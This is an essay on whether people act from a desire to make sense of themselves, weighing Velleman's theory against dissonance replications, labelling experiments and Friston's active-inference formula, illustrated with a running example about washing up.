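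This resembles Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour, which he offered as a rival explanation that needs no motive. Velleman replies that people have to want an answer before they will look for one. Self-enhancement is harder to dismiss as a rival explanation. The students may have changed their minds to avoid feeling foolish for having lied for a dollar, and someone can want to avoid that feeling without wanting to understand herself.

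In the 2014 symposium, Velleman called the drive to match one's behaviour and one's idea of oneself "perhaps the most robust finding of social psychology". Ten years later the evidence looked much weaker. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) reports a test that Vaidis and Sleegers led across 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. One group wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers had stressed that they were free to refuse. The researchers told a second group to write the same kind of essay, and a third group chose to write about something neutral.

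Sleegers (2024) explains in *When Replication Fails* that people who choose to write against their own opinion should feel more dissonance, and change their opinion more, than people who are given no choice. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. Both groups did move towards the position they had argued for, compared with people who wrote a neutral essay. Sleegers said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this second result tends to support the core of dissonance theory.

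It helps Velleman much less. His explanation depends on the difference between people who can account for their behaviour and people who can't. "They told me to" is a good account, so the participants without a choice had nothing to explain and should have changed their opinions less. Both groups may have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. Velleman could answer that the free participants had an explanation too, such as wanting to help with research. That is plausible, but most participants in the older experiments could have given the same explanation. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, discusses military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people go through something much harder to account for than writing an essay.

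### Calling people tidy, charitable or voters

In other experiments, researchers tell people what they are like and observe whether they act accordingly. In 1975 Richard Miller and his colleagues had adults repeatedly tell one group of schoolchildren that they were tidy and another that they ought to be. Both groups dropped less litter, but the children told they ought to be tidy soon littered as much as a control group, while those told they were tidy kept up the improvement. A second experiment found the same pattern with arithmetic. According to Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, the children were fifth graders in the litter experiment and second graders in the arithmetic one, and the final tests came several weeks later.

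"You are tidy" is also more pleasant to hear than "you ought to be tidy", so the effect could simply come from praise. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested that in 1980. They persuaded eight-year-olds to give poor children some of the marbles they had won. They then praised some of the eight-year-olds for giving, told others that they must be the kind of person who likes to help, and said nothing to the rest. Both kinds of remark led children to give more marbles later than those who were told nothing. But when the children could share coloured pencils, only those told that they liked helping gave more. Neither remark affected five- and six-year-olds, who may have been too young to think in terms of lasting traits, and both worked equally well on ten-year-olds.

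The pencil experiment is good evidence that the effect of describing a child as helpful can carry over to new situations in a way that the effect of praising one act does not, but it is weaker evidence of a desire to make sense of oneself. A girl who hears that she is helpful may want to deserve the compliment, or may imagine the adult's approval whenever she helps, as Byrnes's theory implies. Velleman accepts that a wish to look good could explain all the experiments with flattering labels.

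An unflattering label avoids this problem. In 1973 Robert Kraut studied people who had just given to a door-to-door charity collector or refused. The collector called some of the givers charitable and some of the refusers uncharitable. When a different charity came round later, givers who had been called charitable tended to give more than other givers, and refusers who had been called uncharitable tended to give less than other refusers. Lecky would have expected this, though people who have been insulted by a collector may have other reasons for not wanting to give.

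The effect of the most famous label, "voter", has proved the least reliable. In 2011 Christopher Bryan and his colleagues gave people a short pre-election survey that asked about either "being a voter" or "voting". Turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who had read the noun, a very large effect for such a small change in wording. *A field experiment suggests that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) repeated the study on a much larger scale and found no such effect. Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) tried again in the 2016 presidential election, with a plan published in advance, and also found no effect. Few elections attract more attention than that one, so lack of interest is unlikely to explain the result.

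This result is compatible with Velleman's theory. One noun in a survey is unlikely to change what an adult believes about herself, whereas a child may well believe a teacher who calls her tidy every day for a week. But nobody has said how strong a label has to be to change such a belief, so defenders of the theory can count the successes as support and explain the failures by saying that the label didn't change what people believed about themselves.

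### Anger left over from exercise

Most people don't think better of themselves for being angry, so experiments on anger avoid the problem of flattery. In a 1974 study, Dolf Zillmann and his colleagues had someone annoy the participants, who then exercised vigorously. Participants who had to wait before they could retaliate retaliated more than those who could do so straight after exercising.

The explanation seems to be that people who have just got off an exercise bike know why their hearts are pounding. A little later, their hearts are still beating fast, but they think the exercise has worn off, so they attribute the feeling to anger. A follow-up study examined this gap by showing people erotic material at one of three times: while they could still feel the effects of exercise, while they were still physically aroused but thought they had recovered, or after they had actually recovered.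 The middle group reported more sexual arousal than the other two.

Physical arousal alone cannot explain the retaliation, because it was highest in the people who retaliated least. What people believed about their feelings also mattered. Velleman concludes that people acted angrily because they believed they were angry, which made angry behaviour make sense to them. A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks she is furious may want revenge more than someone who thinks she is slightly cross, and may act on that desire without caring whether her behaviour makes sense. The results show that people's beliefs about their motives affect what they do, but not that a desire for self-understanding produces the effect.

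### An equation for acting as expected

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, expresses a similar idea mathematically. In this theory, an agent has a model of the world that assigns a probability to everything it might observe. It can make its model and its observations match better by changing the model, which is perception, or by changing the world, which is action. If Ruth expects a clean sink and sees a dirty one, she can revise her expectation or wash up.

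She chooses between plans by their expected free energy. In words,

expected free energy = expected surprise − expected information gain

and in the symbols that Kiefer (2025) uses in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, slightly simplified,

*G*(π) = −E[log *P*(*o*)] − E[*D*(*Q*(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ *Q*(*s* | π))]

Here π is a plan, *o* is what the agent will observe, and *s* is the state of the world behind the observation. *P*(*o*) is how probable the observation is in advance, according to the agent's model. *Q* stands for the agent's beliefs about the world, and *D* measures how far an observation would change them. E means an average over the plan's likely outcomes. For plans that extend over time, the agent adds up *G* for each future moment. It favours plans with a low *G*, which lead to observations it expects and let it learn something.

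Suppose Ruth can wash the plates or leave them to see whether her son washes them. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he will. With logarithms to base 2, finding out is worth one bit.

| Probability her model gives to a clean sink | Plan | Expected surprise | Information gain | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Wash up | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90% | Leave it to her son | 1.74 | 1 | 0.74 |
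| 70% | Wash up | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| 70% | Leave it to her son | 1.13 | 1 | 0.13 |

She washes up if she strongly expects a clean sink, but if she expects it less strongly, she leaves the plates and learns something about her son.

The formula contains no reward, but rewards can easily be added by converting them into probabilities. If a clean sink has a reward of 2 and a dirty one a reward of 0, raising 2 to the power of each reward gives 4 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The plan that minimises expected surprise under those probabilities is the same plan that maximises expected reward. The conversion also works backwards, so a model that assigns a clean sink a probability of 90 per cent implies a reward 3.17 bits higher than for a dirty one. Kiefer says that in practice the preferred observations work much like a reward function. The formula's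 other term, information gain, is the reward for reducing uncertainty that curiosity researchers already use.

Whether active inference has replaced reward or renamed it therefore depends on what *P*(*o*) represents. Many simulations list the agent's preferred observations separately from its actual predictions. In that case "expectation" is another word for preference, and the formula is a reward function with a bonus for curiosity. Other versions use one model for both prediction and preference, which is a new claim but hard to believe of people. Suppose that Ruth has left the plates in the sink on eight of the last ten nights and wishes she hadn't. She would predict a dirty sink tonight, and if her predictions were also her preferences, she would want one too.

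The observations can include Ruth's own conduct. If she gives a 90 per cent probability to seeing herself wash up, failing to do so would surprise her, so the formula favours acting in character. This is close to Velleman's theory, but people can predict their own behaviour without understanding it. A man who checks six times every night that the oven is off can confidently predict the sixth check, so it doesn't surprise him, but he may still have no idea why he makes it.

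### Sitting in the dark

Critics of active inference ask why an agent that dislikes surprise doesn't find a dark, silent room and stay there. If Ruth turned off the kitchen light and sat on the floor, hardly anything would surprise her.

Defenders have two replies. One is that Ruth's model assigns high probability to food, light and company, so sitting hungry in the dark kitchen would become more surprising the longer she stayed. This works only because her needs are already in *P*(*o*), where evolution presumably put them. A reward theorist makes the same point by saying that evolution made food rewarding. The other reply is that Ruth would learn nothing in the dark, so the information gain would be zero. That gives her a reason to leave whenever there is something to find out, but no reason to look for food before anything else she could learn about.

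Kiefer also discusses a theory with nearly the opposite assumption, that agents seek as much variety in their actions and situations as they can, and so in effect seek surprise. These agents also behave as if they had sensible goals, because they must stay alive to keep experiencing variety. If seeking surprise and avoiding it can both lead agents to look after themselves, the fact that people look after themselves doesn't support either theory.

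Velleman's theory faces its own version of the dark room problem, because Ruth would be very easy to understand if she did one thing every day and nothing else. Velleman avoids the problem by holding that the desire to make sense only regulates other motives, such as hunger, ambition and affection, which drive most of what she does. The desire to make sense therefore cannot by itself draw her towards a monotonous life.

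### Actions that baffle the person who does them

People often do things they can't explain, which is a problem for the theory that they do what they can make sense of. For example, Ruth finds herself eating cold rice out of the saucepan at midnight, though she isn't hungry, doesn't like cold rice, and can't say why she is eating it.

Velleman can say that eating the rice is mere behaviour, like the humming. He also has an explanation for weakness of will. People get used to believing things about themselves before they are true and relying on them to become true, but sometimes they don't. Ruth told herself that she would go straight to bed, and she was wrong about her own motives. Both replies are reasonable, but if every baffling act counts as mere behaviour, none can count against the theory.

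He also makes a testable claim, that a person who starts crying and can't think what she is crying about will begin to stop. If he is right, Ruth will put down the spoon once she notices the rice and can't explain it, even if her urge to eat is as strong as before.

Hazlett (2009), in a review of Velleman's book *How We Get Along*, objects that when he is hungry and bites into a bagel, the bite makes sense, but he isn't *trying* to do something that makes sense. He just wants the bagel. Velleman would answer that a background desire becomes noticeable only when something frustrates it, as when Ruth stopped in the middle of the kitchen. But a simpler explanation is that she had forgotten her goal and so had no next step to take. A robot that lost its instructions would also stop, even if it had no desire to understand itself.

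### Making sense as a slob

If Ruth instead thinks of herself as a slob, leaving the plates makes sense and washing them would need explaining. Velleman recognises this consequence of his theory. The motive that keeps an honest person honest also keeps Lecky's student spelling badly, and it is consistent with the behaviour of the people in Swann's studies who preferred their critics.

Hazlett points out that Velleman's view tends to protect whatever people already believe about themselves, which is a problem for it as ethics. A committed racist, for example, can make no sense of sharing a drinking fountain. Velleman argues that people find it easier to understand themselves when they are honest and share a way of life with others, which puts some pressure on them to improve. But the tendency to protect existing beliefs counts in the theory's favour as psychology, because people do get stuck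 in identities that make them miserable.

The theory does not explain as easily how people change. Velleman suggests that they begin by pretending. In the martial arts classes he took, beginners bowed and recited respectful phrases in Korean before they felt any respect, and most of them came to mean it. Ruth could likewise play the part of a tidy person until she became one. While she is pretending, washing up makes sense as part of the performance.

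This is a good description of how people build an identity, and it fits aspirants like Callard's music student. But it doesn't explain why Ruth would choose to play a tidy person. She already understood herself as a slob, and she could just as easily have pretended to be a gourmet. Something other than the desire for self-understanding has to make tidiness attractive, such as admiration for a tidy friend, so Velleman needs the kind of motive that Byrnes describes.

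### Whether anyone has to be an agent

Velleman wants the theory to set a standard for action as well as explain behaviour. If every action aims at making sense, then everyone who acts is subject to that standard, whatever else they want. The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should care about meeting it. As Clark and colleagues summarise the objection, Ruth could perform "shmactions", which are just like actions except that they do not aim at making sense. She would wash up in the same way but not mind whether she understood why.

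One reply is that nobody can opt out of being an agent. If Ruth asks for a reason to be one, she is already looking for something that would make a choice intelligible to her. But someone can be stuck in a game and still not care about winning it. Enoch's question is mainly about what people ought to do, whereas a theory of motivation only has to answer the factual question of whether some people lack the desire to make sense of themselves. Velleman says that his arguments would still show what an agent *could* be even if Lecky were wrong about human beings, so they cannot show that human beings are like that.

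Phil Clark raises a different doubt in the symposium. Everyone who looks for their keys wants to find them, but it doesn't follow that they have a general desire to find things. Similarly, Ruth might want her washing-up to make sense and later want her reading to make sense, without having a standing desire that explains both. Velleman answers that she also has to choose between washing up and reading, and can do so only if she applies one standard to both. But reward also provides a common standard, so this argument shows at most that she needs some general standard, not that the standard is self-understanding.

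### The same tests as for reward

Velleman's description of Ruth's aim has to include everything she believes about her motives, habits and character, which is far more than any of the reward functions had to include. But he doesn't have to assume that she values being generous, tough or tidy, because in his theory everyone has the same aim and the differences between people come from what they believe about themselves. The theory takes those beliefs as given, though, much as the reward theories took a liking for honesty as given.

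The proposal does badly on whether a brain could compute it. Velleman says that making sense of the world probably cannot be reduced to an algorithm. People do explain themselves somehow, but we would object if a reward theorist said that nobody could write down his reward function. Active inference does provide a formula, but calculating it exactly is infeasible. With three options at each of ten moments, Ruth would have to compare 59,049 plans, so she would need shortcuts that the formula doesn't supply.

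The theory has also predicted little that its rivals do not. In 1972 Mark Snyder and Ebbe Ebbesen reminded some participants of their original opinion before testing whether they had changed it. They thought dissonance theory predicted that the reminder would lead to more change, and they reported evidence against it. Velleman replies that a reminder also makes it harder for people to change their minds without noticing, so the theory makes no definite prediction here. He is probably right, but that means the experiment could not have supported the theory either.

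A fairer test would give people a motive and vary only whether they could explain it. Experimenters could reward participants for choosing the left of two doors, subtly enough that nobody noticed, until most of them preferred it. They could then give half of them a dull but believable explanation, such as that right-handed people tend to turn left. Both groups would receive the same rewards, and nobody would admire them for choosing either door. If past reward is all that matters, the explanation should make no difference. If people want to make sense of what they do, those without an explanation should hesitate more and give up the left-hand door sooner. If people want only to avoid surprise, the explanation should again make no difference, as long as both groups can predict their own choices equally well.
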